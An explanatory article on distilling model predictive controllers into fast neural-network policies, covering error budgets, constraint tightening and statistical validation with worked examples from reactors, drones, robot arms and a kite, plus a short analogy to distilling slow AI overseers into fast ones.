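# Bounding how far a distilled policy can drift from its trusted teacher

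## What is a distilled policy, and why might it be less safe than its teacher?

A policy is any rule that maps the current situation to an action; control engineers call it a controller. Policy distillation trains a fast policy, the student, on the outputs of a slower one, the teacher. The student is usually a neural network that learns from a large table of situations, each paired with the action the teacher chose. Engineers distil a policy when the teacher decides well but too slowly. The student answers in a fraction of the time, but its answer is almost never exactly the teacher's. So even if the teacher keeps a machine within its safety limits, the student might not.

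The idea goes back at least to 1995, when Parisini and Zoppoli proposed using a neural network in place of a planning controller, according to the review *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* by Gonzalez Arango, Asadi and colleagues (2023). The state is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as a vehicle's position and speed. The action is whatever the policy sets, such as the force on the brakes. A constraint is a limit on states or actions. Cannon's Oxford lecture notes, *C21 Model Predictive Control* (2023), separate hard constraints, which the system must always satisfy, from soft ones, which a controller may break if it has no alternative. The policy and its surroundings form a closed loop, in which the action changes the state and the new state determines the next action. This is written x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)), where x is the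 state, u is the action, k is the step number, and f is the rule that gives the next state.

### Planning at every step

The teacher in this work is usually model predictive control (MPC). At each step, the controller measures the current state and uses a model of the system, its own version of f, to predict where a sequence of actions would lead over the next N steps (the horizon). A solver looks for the sequence with the lowest total cost, such as distance from a target plus energy spent, among those that satisfy every constraint. The controller applies only the first action of that sequence, then measures the state again and replans, which lets it correct for small errors in the model.

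Engineers also want such a controller to be stable and recursively feasible. Stability means, roughly, that the state moves towards the target and then stays close to it. Recursive feasibility means that if an admissible plan exists now, one will exist at every later step. Without it, the controller can reach a state from which no admissible plan exists. The solver then returns no solution and, as *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) points out, the policy fails to produce an action. The standard remedy is to require every plan to end in a region where a simple backup rule can keep the system within its limits forever. At the next step, the controller can then always form a new admissible plan by adding one backup action to the end of what remains of the old one.

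Cannon notes that the interval between actions has to be at least as long as this computation takes, and ideally much longer. Cannon gives a typical solution time on an ordinary computer of about 2 milliseconds for a linear model with 10 variables and 100 constraints, and about 10 seconds for a nonlinear model of an inverted pendulum, also with 10 variables. In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) simulated a chemical reactor that needed an action every 0.1 seconds. Their solver took 0.71 seconds on average, and their network took 3 milliseconds.

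The power tool in *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (Benazet, Ricca and colleagues, 2025) has a tighter time limit. Its hammer strikes up to 40 times a second, and the motor needs a new command every millisecond. On a desktop processor, the optimisation took 115.9 milliseconds on average and 326 at worst. A network with five layers of 50 neurons took 0.24 milliseconds, though its slowest evaluation took 1.64 milliseconds, which was still too long.

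For linear systems, engineers can sometimes solve the problem for every state beforehand and store the answers. But *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) explains that the number of regions in that store can grow exponentially with the number of constraints. Much of a neural network's appeal is that each evaluation takes the same amount of computation, however many examples it was trained on.

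### A vehicle near a wall

*Recursive feasibility*, a page of online course notes, contains a small numerical example that can be read as a vehicle driving toward a wall. Position and speed must both stay between −1 and 1, and the wall is at position 1. At each step, position increases by the speed plus 0.4 times the acceleration, and speed increases by the acceleration. The vehicle starts at position −1 with speed 1, and each plan covers three steps.

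If the brakes can reduce speed by 0.3 per step, the planner always finds a plan. If they can reduce it by only 0.25, the planner finds a plan at the first step but none at the second. Full braking takes the vehicle to −0.10, then 0.55, then 0.95, all short of the wall, so a three-step plan appears safe. But at 0.95 the vehicle is still moving at 0.25, and the fourth step takes it past the wall to 1.10, because it needed 2.10 units of road to stop and had only 2.00.

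So a vehicle can be within every limit and still be certain to break one later, whatever actions it takes. The notes also compute the set of states from which some sequence of actions keeps the vehicle within the limits forever. With the weaker brakes, that set covers about 65% of the states within the limits.

Once the planner has a proper condition on where its plans must end, it never enters a lost state. If its goal is to reach the wall as quickly as possible, it will hold its speed until it must brake to avoid such a state. If this brings the vehicle to position 0.45 at speed 0.5, two steps of full braking carry it to 0.85 and then to exactly 1.00, where it stands still.

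A student that copies this planner brakes at 0.24 instead of 0.25 in the first of those two steps. The vehicle is then at 0.854, moving at 0.26, and even full braking takes it to 1.014, which is inside the wall. If the trip lasts 1,000 steps and the student matches its teacher perfectly in the other 999, its average error is 0.00001.

A planner that correctly finds the best performance within a limit will often operate at that limit. Similarly, *Economic Optimization in MPC* (Amrit, 2008) explains that fluctuations force a process plant to run away from its most profitable point to respect its constraints, and that steadier control lets it run closer to that point. A teacher that performs very well may therefore leave very little room for a copy's errors, unless its designers require a margin.

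### Which error matters

Alsmeier and colleagues define the approximation error in state x as e(x) = κ(x) − κ_NN(x), the teacher's action minus the network's. This gives a number, or a list of numbers, for each state, and there are several ways to summarize them.

The average error is the mean size of e(x) over some collection of states. Training usually reduces it, and published results often report it first. The worst-case error is the largest size of e(x) anywhere in a region. For the vehicle it was 0.01, a thousand times the average. An error of that size in the middle of an empty yard would have done no harm, but a bound on the average gives almost no information about where errors occur.

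The error along the student's own path is the largest error over the states the student reaches. It needs separate attention because the student's actions determine which states come next. A test on states from the teacher's trips would never have included position 0.854 at speed 0.26, because the teacher would never have gone there. The teacher's action in that state is undefined, since its optimisation has no solution there.

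Gonzalez Arango and colleagues describe an early case in which this kind of error damaged stability. A network that copied an MPC controller could give a small non-zero output when the system was already at its target, and the system then began to move away. The network's designers had to force the output to zero at the target by hand. Gonzalez Arango and colleagues consider some copying error unavoidable in practice and warn that it can grow over time in closed loop.

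Benazet and colleagues measured both the average error and the path error of their wrench controller. The mean error in motor torque was 0.093%. They then simulated 35,000 runs under the network's control, compared the network with the planner at every step, and counted a run as a success only if the error stayed below 2% throughout. The success rate was 97.99%, so roughly 700 runs had at least one larger error, which could not have been predicted from the mean error alone. An error above 2% does not necessarily break a constraint, and the network kept the hammer within its limit in the 40 consecutive impacts that they plot.

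Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026) state in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* that small approximation errors alone do not generally guarantee that a system keeps its constraints or remains stable. In *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023) observed such failures in two simulated benchmarks, where applying the network's action every time led to "non-negligible constraint violations".

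A guarantee about the error can be deterministic or probabilistic. A deterministic guarantee covers every state in a stated region, provided its assumptions hold. A probabilistic guarantee covers most cases, with a stated probability and confidence level. Hertneck and colleagues, for instance, conclude with 99% confidence that their reactor is stable and satisfies its constraints with a probability of at least 99%. The probability means that at most one in a hundred random starting states may lead to instability or a violated constraint. The confidence level accounts for the small chance that the test drew an unusually easy sample. Both figures depend on the distribution the starting states were drawn from, so the guarantee doesn't cover a plant that starts up under other conditions.

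The strength of a probabilistic guarantee also depends on whether the probability is over whole runs or individual states. Hertneck and colleagues sampled whole runs. A guarantee that covers 99% of individual states is much weaker, because every run might pass through the remaining 1%. For example, the last stretch before the wall is a small share of all the places a vehicle can be, but every trip to the wall crosses it. For this reason, Wang and colleagues caution that their sampled bound, which may fail at some states, does not by itself establish safety in closed loop.

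### Slow overseers and fast copies

A similar trade-off arises in overseeing AI systems. An overseer might be a person, a committee, or a model with plenty of time to think. If it deliberates, consults others and checks its facts, its judgments may deserve trust, but it cannot review every action of a system that takes thousands an hour. One answer is to collect its judgments and train a fast model to reproduce them. The slow overseer is then the teacher, the fast model is the student, and the student's actions are verdicts or pieces of text. Some proposals repeat this step, using copies of each student to build a stronger overseer for the next round (iterated distillation and amplification).

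The wall also has a counterpart, the limit of what an overseer can safely permit. An overseer that refused everything doubtful would be easy to copy safely but not very useful, while one that permits as much as it safely can will make many decisions close to that limit. There is no obvious counterpart to f, the equations that predict the vehicle's next state. Reiter and colleagues mention work that treats AlphaZero, the program that plays chess, shogi and go, as a form of MPC, because it too looks ahead before it moves. But AlphaZero can compute the next position from the exact rules of the game. Every calculation in the vehicle example used equations for what happens next, and no one has such equations for how a user, a codebase or a market will respond to a language model's actions.

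### What a guarantee needs

Hertneck and colleagues based their guarantee for the student on a safe teacher, a tolerable level of error, and evidence that the student's error stays below that level. Much later work takes the same approach.

The teacher must meet a stricter safety requirement than usual, satisfying the constraints even if every action it takes is slightly wrong. Engineers arrange this by making it plan within stricter limits than the real ones (constraint tightening). The teacher must also be safe in the real world, not only in its model, because the student can at best match the teacher's safety. On the real wrench, Benazet and colleagues' network settled at a spring angle of about 0.16 radians when the target was 0.2. They suspect a mismatch between the hardware and the simulation behind the training data, which a more faithful copy of the teacher would not have fixed.

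The tolerable error, or error budget, is the largest approximation error under which the safety argument still holds. For the reactor, Hertneck and colleagues set it at 0.0051 on a coolant flow that runs from 0 to 2, about a quarter of one percent of the range, and designed the teacher to absorb errors of that size. In the wrench study, a run that stays under 2% shows that the student is faithful but doesn't prove that it is safe, because the wrench's planner leaves no margin for copying errors and its limit on the spring angle is soft.

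In *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) first set an error budget ε, then alternate between training the network and checking it until it meets the budget in a probabilistic sense. Alsmeier and colleagues instead prove that ‖e(x)‖ ≤ ε at every state in the region, using the density of the training examples and bounds on how sharply the teacher's and the student's actions can change from one state to the next. The proof is only as reliable as those bounds, which someone has to supply.

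## How can a teacher leave room for its student's errors?

In every state x, the student's action equals the teacher's action π(x) plus some error d. If that error never exceeds a bound η, the student's closed loop follows the equation

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)) + d(t)), with ‖d(t)‖ ≤ η.

The same equation describes the teacher controlling a machine whose slightly faulty actuator adds a small disturbance to every command. Hertneck and colleagues use an established control engineering method for such disturbances to design a teacher that keeps the system within its limits under every possible sequence of disturbances up to size η. If the student's errors never exceed η, they form one of those sequences, so the student also keeps the system within its limits.

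The argument works for any student, whatever causes its errors. Alsmeier and colleagues list versions that fit a Gaussian process or a kernel interpolant instead of a neural network. But the teacher must also be safe against combinations of errors that a real student would rarely make, such as braking too weakly at every step of an approach to a wall. Much of the method's downside comes from guarding against these combinations.

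An ordinary planner may have no tolerance for errors. Köhler, Soloperto and colleagues (2019) point out in *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems* that hard limits on the state can make a planner's natural margin for error arbitrarily small, or remove it. For example, the planner that stopped its vehicle exactly at the wall had no margin. The most direct remedy is to search at each step for the plan with the best worst case over all disturbances (min-max MPC), but Köhler and colleagues consider the computation prohibitive.

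The teacher's computing time matters even though the student will replace it, because producing the training data means running the teacher in a very large number of states. Hertneck and colleagues used 1.6 million examples for their reactor. At 0.71 seconds each, one processor would need about 13 days to compute them, and a much slower teacher would make the method impractical. Constraint tightening is a compromise that requires less computation. The teacher plans with the ordinary, undisturbed model but within stricter limits than the real ones, which takes about as long as planning with the real limits.

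### Stricter limits for later steps

The planner is given the current state, but its predictions become less reliable the further ahead they reach. Suppose the vehicle near the wall brakes at 0.24 instead of 0.25. In that example, a change in braking alters the speed by the same amount within one step and the position by 0.4 times as much, so after one step the speed is off by 0.01 and the position by 0.004. If nothing corrects the speed, each further step adds another 0.01 to the position error, which reaches 0.014 after two steps and 0.024 after three. Any later braking errors add position errors that grow in the same way.

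For each step of the plan, engineers calculate how far the real state could be from the predicted one and move every limit inwards by that distance. This margin is zero for the present state and grows along the plan. The region around the planned path that must contain the real path is called a tube.

The planned actions need a margin too. Alsmeier and colleagues use the example of a simulated drone whose thrust can range from −30 to 30 newtons, with an error budget of 3 newtons. The teacher may plan only thrusts between −27 and 27 newtons, so that the student's thrust stays within the drone's limits.

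To calculate the margins for the state, engineers first convert the error in the action into an error in the next state. They multiply it by a Lipschitz constant, which here is the most the next state can change per unit of change in the action. For the reactor this constant is 0.0055, because the state can change little in a step of 0.1 seconds. An error of 0.0051 in the coolant flow therefore moves the next state by at most 0.000028, while the state may range from −0.2 to 0.2 around its target. One such error is harmless, but errors that accumulate over a plan of 180 steps can be a problem.

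The terminal set, the region where every plan must end, also needs slack. Without disturbances, the backup rule only has to keep the state inside this region, but with them it has to bring the state far enough inside that the remaining effect of an error cannot carry it out again. Alsmeier and colleagues use two nested regions. Every plan must end in the inner region, and the backup rule returns the state to it from anywhere in the outer region in a single step.

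### Why the next plan always exists

Recursive feasibility now has to hold even though the student never follows the teacher's plan exactly. Hertneck and colleagues prove that it does by constructing a new plan from the old one.

Suppose the teacher has a plan at time t that satisfies all the tightened limits. The student carries out the first action with an error of at most η, so the system arrives near the state the plan predicted. The new plan consists of the rest of the old one, with a correction at each step that steers the system back towards the old path, and one backup action at the end. The new path starts slightly off the old one and gradually approaches it.

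The new path must satisfy the limits too. A point that was k steps ahead in the old plan is now only k − 1 steps ahead, where the limit is a little looser. Hertneck and colleagues choose the tightening so that this loosening equals the greatest possible distance between the two paths at that point. If the old path satisfied the stricter limit, the new path therefore satisfies the looser one. The slack in the terminal set ensures that the final state also meets its constraint. So an admissible plan exists at time t + 1, and the same argument applies at every later step.

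The correction appears only in the proof, so neither the teacher nor the student has to apply it. The designers need only a few constants that describe how well it would work. The proof constructs a plan only to show that at least one exists, so the solver can choose a better one.

This also fills a gap in the definition of the approximation error, which had no value once the careless student near the wall reached a state where its teacher had no plan. If a teacher has enough margin and its student stays within the budget, the teacher has a plan in every state the student reaches. The error is then defined along the student's whole path, and engineers need to bound it only in states where the teacher has a plan.

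### Margins that grow without limit

Alsmeier and colleagues calculate the tightening from a second Lipschitz constant, L, the largest factor by which one step of the system can magnify a difference between two states. Let w be the largest disturbance that can enter the state in one step. After one step the real state is at most w away from the predicted one. During the next step this difference grows to at most Lw, and a new disturbance of up to w joins it. After n steps the distance is at most

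w + Lw + L²w + … + Lⁿ⁻¹w = w (Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1).

If L is below 1, this radius levels off. If L equals 1, it grows linearly, and if L is above 1, it can grow exponentially.

For the drone, which moves only up and down, L is 1.05 and each step lasts 0.05 seconds. An error of 3 newtons in the thrust changes the speed of the 1-kilogram drone by 0.15 metres per second in one step. Alsmeier and colleagues add 0.001 for all other disturbances, so w is 0.151. The plan covers 30 steps, and the largest radius, at step 29, is

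0.151 × (1.05²⁹ − 1)/0.05 ≈ 9.4.

The drone's altitude may range from −20 to 40 metres and its speed from −25 to 25 metres per second. Moving both ends of each range inward by the radius shortens the altitude range by about 31% and the speed range by about 37%, according to the paper.

The plan looks only 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds, ahead, which Alsmeier and colleagues describe as a compromise between looking further ahead and being less conservative. A slightly longer plan would be impossible. At step 37, the upper limit on altitude would fall below the drone's target of 25 metres, and at step 46, the tightening would rule out every speed.

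The main example, a chemical reactor with four concentrations, is more sensitive. L is 1.11, w is 0.0035, and each concentration has an allowed range of width 0.4. In a ten-step plan, the formula gives a radius of about 0.05 at step 9, which removes a quarter of each range when subtracted at both ends. If the plan extended to step 20, none of the range would be left.

These margins are so large because the Lipschitz rule doesn't account for corrections during the plan. The drone's controller measures the state and chooses a new thrust 20 times a second, but the rule treats each disturbance as if it could grow at the fastest possible rate until the plan ends.

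### Margins that level off

Hertneck and colleagues take the corrections into account. They assume that some feedback rule can make any two nearby paths of the system approach each other, a property called incremental stabilizability. A function V measures the gap between the paths, roughly as a squared distance, and under the feedback rule V shrinks by a factor ρ below 1 at every step. The distance itself then shrinks by √ρ. Each disturbance now fades instead of growing, and the sum becomes

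ε_k = ε (1 − √ρᵏ)/(1 − √ρ).

Here ε is the fraction by which the limits must be tightened to allow for a single disturbance, and it is proportional to the error budget η. At step k of the plan, the teacher must stay within a fraction 1 − ε_k of the normal limits. The formula is the same geometric series as before, with √ρ in place of L.

For the reactor in their study, ρ is 0.9913 and ε is 0.0022. The square root of ρ is about 0.9956, so a gap between two paths closes by less than half a percent per step. This is slow, but it is enough. At step 180, which is 18 seconds ahead, √ρ¹⁸⁰ is about 0.46 and the tightening is

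0.0022 × (1 − 0.46)/0.0044 ≈ 0.27.

The tightening has reduced a limit of 0.2 on the state to about 0.145. It never exceeds 0.0022/0.0044, or about 50%, however long the plan is. Hertneck and colleagues report that 51.7% of the original size remains as the plan's length approaches infinity, slightly more than these rounded constants give.

Under the Lipschitz rule, a longer plan also makes the condition at its end harder to meet, because a disturbance has more time to grow before it reaches the terminal set. Under the contraction rule, a longer plan makes the condition easier to meet because the disturbance has more time to fade. Hertneck and colleagues suggest lengthening the plan if the terminal set fails its check.

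The designer has to show that the contraction happens. For the reactor, Hertneck and colleagues laid a grid over the allowed states and actions, solved a set of matrix inequalities at the grid points, and then computed ρ from pairs of nearby states. The result extends to the points in between only if the grid is dense enough. Alsmeier and colleagues note that a feedback controller might slow the growth of their own margins, but that adding one does not guarantee contraction without further assumptions and analysis.

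*A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Safe Mobile Robot* (2025) applies the same kind of contraction condition to robots that must avoid obstacles, and again obtains a tube whose size stays bounded.

### A budget of 10⁻⁴¹

Hertneck and colleagues compare their reactor design with an earlier method for copying MPC, from *Approximate Model Predictive Control Laws for Constrained Nonlinear Discrete-Time Systems* (Pin, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2013). That method also guarantees stability despite a lasting approximation error, but it tightens the limits with a Lipschitz constant. On the same reactor, it would have allowed an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹, compared with 0.0051 under the contraction rule. Computers normally store numbers near 1 with a precision of about 10⁻¹⁶, so a network running in ordinary arithmetic could not meet the 10⁻⁴¹ bound, however long it was trained.

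Hertneck and colleagues do not derive the figure, but an older paper, *Robust Receding-Horizon Control of Nonlinear Systems with State Dependent Uncertainties* by Pin, Magni and colleagues, shows how such numbers arise. It limits the disturbance to at most L^(1−N) times a fixed distance, where N is the number of steps in the plan and the distance measures the room around the region where the plan must end. The limit follows because a disturbance today can move the last predicted state by up to L^(N−1) times its own size, and a single action must still be able to bring the displaced state into that region.

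With a plan of 180 steps, the exponent is −179. If L is 1.05, as for the drone, the formula divides the available room by about 6,000. If L is 1.3, it divides it by more than 10²⁰, and if L is 1.7, by more than 10⁴¹. The reactor itself need not be that delicate. The room is so small because the formula lets every error grow at its maximum rate for 179 steps, even though a controller would be correcting the system all the time.

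The error budget therefore depends partly on the mathematics engineers use to analyse the system. When a method gives an impractically small budget, the student may still be safe with much larger errors, and a better account of how the system recovers may be enough to prove it.

### One budget for two kinds of error

A real machine also departs from its model, and this has the same effect as a copying error: the next state is not the one that the teacher predicted. Nubert, Köhler and colleagues (2020), in *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator*, therefore use a single budget for both. They design the teacher to withstand a total disturbance w̄ in each step, measure how much of it the model's inaccuracy can take up, and leave the rest for the student:

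w̄_student = w̄ − w̄_model.

The proof needs only the triangle inequality. The distance between the state the teacher predicted and the state the machine reaches is at most the deviation caused by the student plus the deviation caused by the model. Both deviations are measured in the next state, so an error in the action counts only to the extent that it changes that state. Nubert and colleagues find this criterion less conservative than a fixed bound on the action.

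Nubert and colleagues tried the method on four joints of a KUKA robot arm. Their model assumed that the controller could set each joint's acceleration directly, but lower-level controllers turn these commands into motor torques imperfectly. They recorded movements of the arm and compared each new state with the model's prediction. The largest mismatch was 0.06, and they designed the teacher for mismatches of up to 0.1. The extra 0.04 allowed for mismatches that the recordings might have missed, not for the student's errors.

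This teacher chose a new action every 0.4 seconds, while a simple feedback rule made corrections 1,000 times a second. In thousands of runs, the arm never came close to hitting an obstacle. Nubert and colleagues attribute this to the margin for model mismatch and describe the result as "safe but conservative operation".

They designed a faster version of the teacher for the student to learn from, with a new action every 0.04 seconds. They dropped the external obstacles to make it easier to learn, but kept the rule that the arm must not hit itself. The student took 11 numbers as input: four joint angles, four joint speeds and three coordinates of the target. It was a network with 20 hidden layers and about 5 million parameters, which they trained on roughly 50 million examples. It needed about 1 millisecond per action, 200 times less than the teacher. The arm reacted to a new target within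 40 milliseconds, compared with 400 to 800 under the original teacher.

But the student met its error budget at only about 90% of the sampled points. One second of movement contains 25 steps, so if errors at different steps were independent, only about 7% of one-second runs would stay within the budget throughout. Real errors are not independent, so the true share may be quite different. Nubert and colleagues accept that 90% is too low for a high-probability guarantee on whole runs. They observed no failures in the reported experiments, which is encouraging evidence that the arm works, but the method was meant to supply a proof.

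The student also sometimes exceeded the limits on joint acceleration. Nubert and colleagues blame mainly the combination of a strong feedback rule and noisy measurements. Their error budget allowed for errors in the model and the student, but not in the measurements. They suggest either gentler feedback or a design that takes the noise into account.

### The price of the margin

A larger budget makes the student easier to train but restricts the teacher more. In the reactor, the tightening is proportional to the budget, so doubling the budget to about 0.01 would have raised the tightening at step 180 from 27% to about 55% and left almost no room for a very long plan. A much smaller budget would have left the teacher nearly unrestricted, but might have required more accuracy than Hertneck and colleagues could train into a network. They leave the choice of budget to the designer.

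A restricted teacher can find an admissible plan from fewer starting states. The guarantee covers only those states, so it doesn't protect a system that starts elsewhere, even if the system is within its real limits and a less restricted controller could have handled it safely. From the covered states, the teacher stays away from the limits and loses the performance it could have gained by operating closer to them.

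The system may also never settle exactly at its target. As long as the student's errors continue, Hertneck and colleagues can prove only that the state reaches and stays in a small region around the target. The size of the region depends on the error budget. If the budget is small enough, the simple backup controller can take over near the target and remove the remaining deviation.

Designers can reduce these drawbacks by not assuming the worst disturbance everywhere. The method of Köhler and colleagues lets the size of the disturbance depend on the state and action, and computes the tube along each candidate plan during optimization. The teacher then keeps wide margins only where the disturbance can be large, and tends to avoid regions of high uncertainty. For the robot arm, Nubert and colleagues found that mismatch increased with acceleration, so this kind of bound would allow smaller margins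 for slow movements. The same approach could also allow smaller margins in states where the student is known to be more accurate.

A margin is guaranteed to be large enough only if the assumptions behind it hold. Köhler and colleagues assume a known set that contains every possible disturbance. Nubert and colleagues estimated their set from recorded movements, but a heavier load or a worn joint could produce a larger mismatch than any in the sample. The theorem would then no longer rule out a collision, though the arm might still not hit anything, since the worst combination of errors is rare.

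The drone shows how easily this could happen. The student's error accounts for 0.150 of its one-step disturbance of 0.151, leaving only 0.001 for everything else. This remainder corresponds to an unexpected acceleration of 0.02 metres per second squared. A real drone that weighed 3 grams more than the 1 kilogram in the model would exceed that while hovering. The guarantee depends only on the total disturbance, so a student more accurate than required would leave room for the extra weight. But if the student used its full allowance, the guarantee would fail even though the student had copied its teacher as accurately as the design required.

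## What can tests show about the student's error?

Training alone doesn't show that a student's errors stay within the error budget. In principle, a large enough neural network can copy almost any teacher as closely as desired, but Hertneck and colleagues note that it is hard to guarantee in advance that a particular network will meet a given bound. They therefore test the network after training it. The test uses only the network's outputs, so it would work equally well for any other kind of student.

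### 34,980 runs of a simulated reactor

The state of Hertneck and colleagues' reactor is its temperature and a concentration, and the controller sets the coolant flow. The target operating point is unstable, so the reactor moves away from it without correction. They laid a fine grid over the allowed states and computed the teacher's action wherever it had an admissible plan. They then trained a network of about 100 neurons on the resulting 1.6 million examples.

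Each test run simulated the reactor under the network's control, starting from a state drawn at random from those in which the teacher has a plan. At every step, the simulation also computed what the teacher would have done. The run ended when the reactor reached the terminal set, where the backup rule can take over. A run counted as a success only if the network's error stayed within the budget of 0.0051 at every step.

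Of the 34,980 runs, 99.87% succeeded, so about 45 failed. The proof doesn't cover those failed runs, though the reactor may still have stayed within its limits.

Comparing the network with its teacher in 34,980 separate states would have taken far less computation, but it would not have shown how often the student's own path leads into states where its error is too large. Separate runs are also statistically independent because their starting states are independent. Within a run, each state depends on the one before, so 180 successive states provide less evidence than 180 unrelated ones. Nubert and colleagues adopted the same test for their robot arm, but their student was not accurate enough for a high-probability guarantee.

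### From a sample to a guarantee

The success rate in a sample, μ̃, can be higher than the true rate, μ. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that n independent runs mislead by a margin of t or more:

P(|μ̃ − μ| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

Hertneck and colleagues allow a 1% chance of a misleading sample. Setting the right-hand side to 0.01 and solving for t gives

t = √(ln(2/0.01) / 2n) = √(5.298 / 69,960) ≈ 0.0087.

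With 99% confidence, the true success rate is at least 0.9987 − 0.0087 = 0.99. In every successful run, the reactor is stable and within its limits because the teacher's tightened constraints leave room for errors of that size.

The margin depends only on the number of runs and the confidence level, and halving it takes four times as many runs. Benazet and colleagues used almost the same number of runs for their impact wrench, so their margin is also 0.0087. Subtracting it from their observed rate of 97.99% gives a guaranteed rate of 97.12%, just above their target of 97%.

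Hoeffding's inequality has to hold even for a student that fails half the time, when samples vary most. This makes it wasteful for a student that rarely fails. Yu and colleagues use the empirical Bernstein inequality instead, which takes the variance observed in the sample, s², into account. Its margin is

√(2s² ln(2/δ) / n) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where δ is the permitted chance of a misleading sample. In their test, 90.95% of 100,000 runs stayed within budget. At 99.999% confidence, the Bernstein margin guarantees 90.47% and Hoeffding's guarantees 90.17%. The gain is small because a failure rate of 9% is not very rare. With the reactor's numbers it would be much larger: the margin would shrink from 0.0087 to about 0.001, and the same 34,980 runs would guarantee about 99.8%.

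Generating the examples, training the network and testing it took Hertneck and colleagues roughly 500 hours on a four-core computer, though they note that running the sampling and the tests in parallel would shorten this considerably. The test takes long because the slow teacher must compute an action at every step of every run. Once trained, the network computes each action in 3 milliseconds, while the teacher takes 0.71 seconds. To operate for about 70 hours, the teacher would need the same 500 hours of computation.

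### Testing again after a failure

If the guaranteed rate is too low, Hertneck and colleagues add more runs and check again. If it is still too low at some maximum number of runs, they retrain the network and start over. Their final guaranteed rate was almost exactly the 99% target, as expected, since the procedure stops once it reaches the target.

Hoeffding's inequality applies only when the number of runs is fixed beforehand. Every further check gives an inadequate student another chance to pass because of a lucky sample. If 20 inadequate students each had a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be about 18%.

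Yu and colleagues enlarge the training set or the network after each failure. When a network passes, they test it again on a fresh set of starting states, and it must pass that test too. This second test removes most of the advantage of repeated attempts, although a designer who started again after every failed confirmation would gradually regain it. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) similarly uses test runs that are independent of both training and the choice of model. It gives any run that ends early the worst possible score, so crashes still count in the average.

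In Yu and colleagues' tests, the error budget was only 0.00026 for an action that ranges from −2 to 2, and about 9% of runs exceeded it at least once despite 6 million training examples. Yet all 500,000 runs they simulated reached the target without breaking a constraint. They take this as a sign that the theoretical guarantee is conservative. A test that only checks whether the system stays within its limits doesn't need the teacher, so each run takes much less computation.

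### A kite that must stay above 100 metres

Such tests are also useful when designers cannot calculate an error budget. Karg, Alamo and Lucia (2021), in *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers*, study a simulated kite that tows a boat. The wind varies, the measurements are noisy, and the controller has to estimate the kite's orientation. Because they believe engineers cannot in general bound all the resulting errors in a nonlinear system, Karg and colleagues choose the teacher's safety margin by trial and test whether it is large enough.

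The kite must stay at least 100 metres high, but it performs best close to that height. Karg and colleagues made four versions of the teacher, which plan to stay 0, 2, 4 or 6 metres above the limit, and trained a separate student on 80,000 examples from each. They tested all four students on the same 1,388 simulated one-minute flights, with random winds, starting positions and measurement errors.

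Hertneck and colleagues recorded only whether each run succeeded. Karg and colleagues give each run a number, which they call a performance indicator. Here it is how far the kite sank below 100 metres at its lowest point, or how close it came if it stayed above. It could also be the average violation or the average thrust. They rank the runs from worst to best, discard a fixed number of the worst ones, and use the next value as a bound. With enough runs, they can be confident that a new run will exceed that bound with probability at most q. The required number is

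n ≥ (1/q) × [k + ln(M/δ) + √(2k ln(M/δ))],

where k is the number of discarded runs, M is the number of students under comparison, and δ is again the chance of a misleading sample. Karg and colleagues set q to 2%, δ to one in a million and k to 3. With four students, ln(M/δ) is 15.2, the bracket is 27.75, and n is 1,388.

| Teacher's margin | Runs that went below 100 m | Fourth-worst run | Average thrust |
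|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 728 | 1.68 m too low | 227.5 kN |
| 2 m | 8 | 0.27 m too low | 226.0 kN |
| 4 m | 3 | 0.32 m to spare | 224.2 kN |
| 6 m | 1 | 1.82 m to spare | 222.2 kN |

The students with margins of 4 and 6 metres both pass. Karg and colleagues prefer the 4-metre student because it produces more thrust. Its margin reduces thrust by about 1.5%.

Discarding the worst runs is valid because the designers choose how many to discard before the test and add extra runs to compensate. If they discarded none, 761 runs would be enough, but a single violation would disqualify a student. The student with the 4-metre margin failed in about 0.2% of runs, so it would fail the test without discards about four times in five. The method does not limit how far the kite can sink in the worst 2% of flights.

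The formula also accounts for repeated attempts, as long as the designers list all the candidates beforehand. Because M appears only inside a logarithm, comparing 400 students instead of four would raise the number of runs from 1,388 to 1,686.

The guarantee covers flights of one minute. If each minute of a longer flight carried an independent 2% risk of failure, the kite would have only a 30% chance of staying above its limit for an hour. The observed failure rate was about a tenth of that 2%, but the test guarantees only that the rate is no higher than 2%.

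### A bound with exceptions

Wang and colleagues sample starting states instead of whole runs. Their student outputs a complete plan, and they want to show that this plan's objective value is never much worse than the best plan's. If that is true at every state in a suitable region, the system stays in the region and approaches its target.

The student's cost has no simple formula, so one study divides the region of states into smaller pieces and estimates an upper bound on the cost in each. It samples 165 states from a piece and fits a plane that lies on or above the student's cost at all of them, as closely as possible. A theorem from scenario optimisation, the study of optimisation problems with randomly sampled constraints, then shows with 99% confidence that the plane is a valid bound for at least 95% of the states in that piece. 165 samples are enough because the state consists of only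 two numbers, the water levels in two tanks, so the plane has only three coefficients to fit.

The stability proof, however, works step by step and requires the bound to hold at every state the system visits. At an exception, the student's plan may have a far higher cost than the bound allows, and the system may then leave the region where the proof applies. This is why Wang and colleagues caution against treating their bound as a closed-loop guarantee. The 99% confidence also applies to each piece separately, so among 100 pieces, an average of one could have exceptions at more than 5% of its states.

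Sampling whole runs avoids this difficulty, because an exception is then an entire run, and it doesn't affect the proof for the others.

### Failures too rare to observe

Suppose that a run fails with probability q. The chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − q)ⁿ, or about e^(−qn) when q is small. To conclude with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below q, this chance must be at most 1%, which requires

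n ≥ ln(100)/q ≈ 4.6/q.

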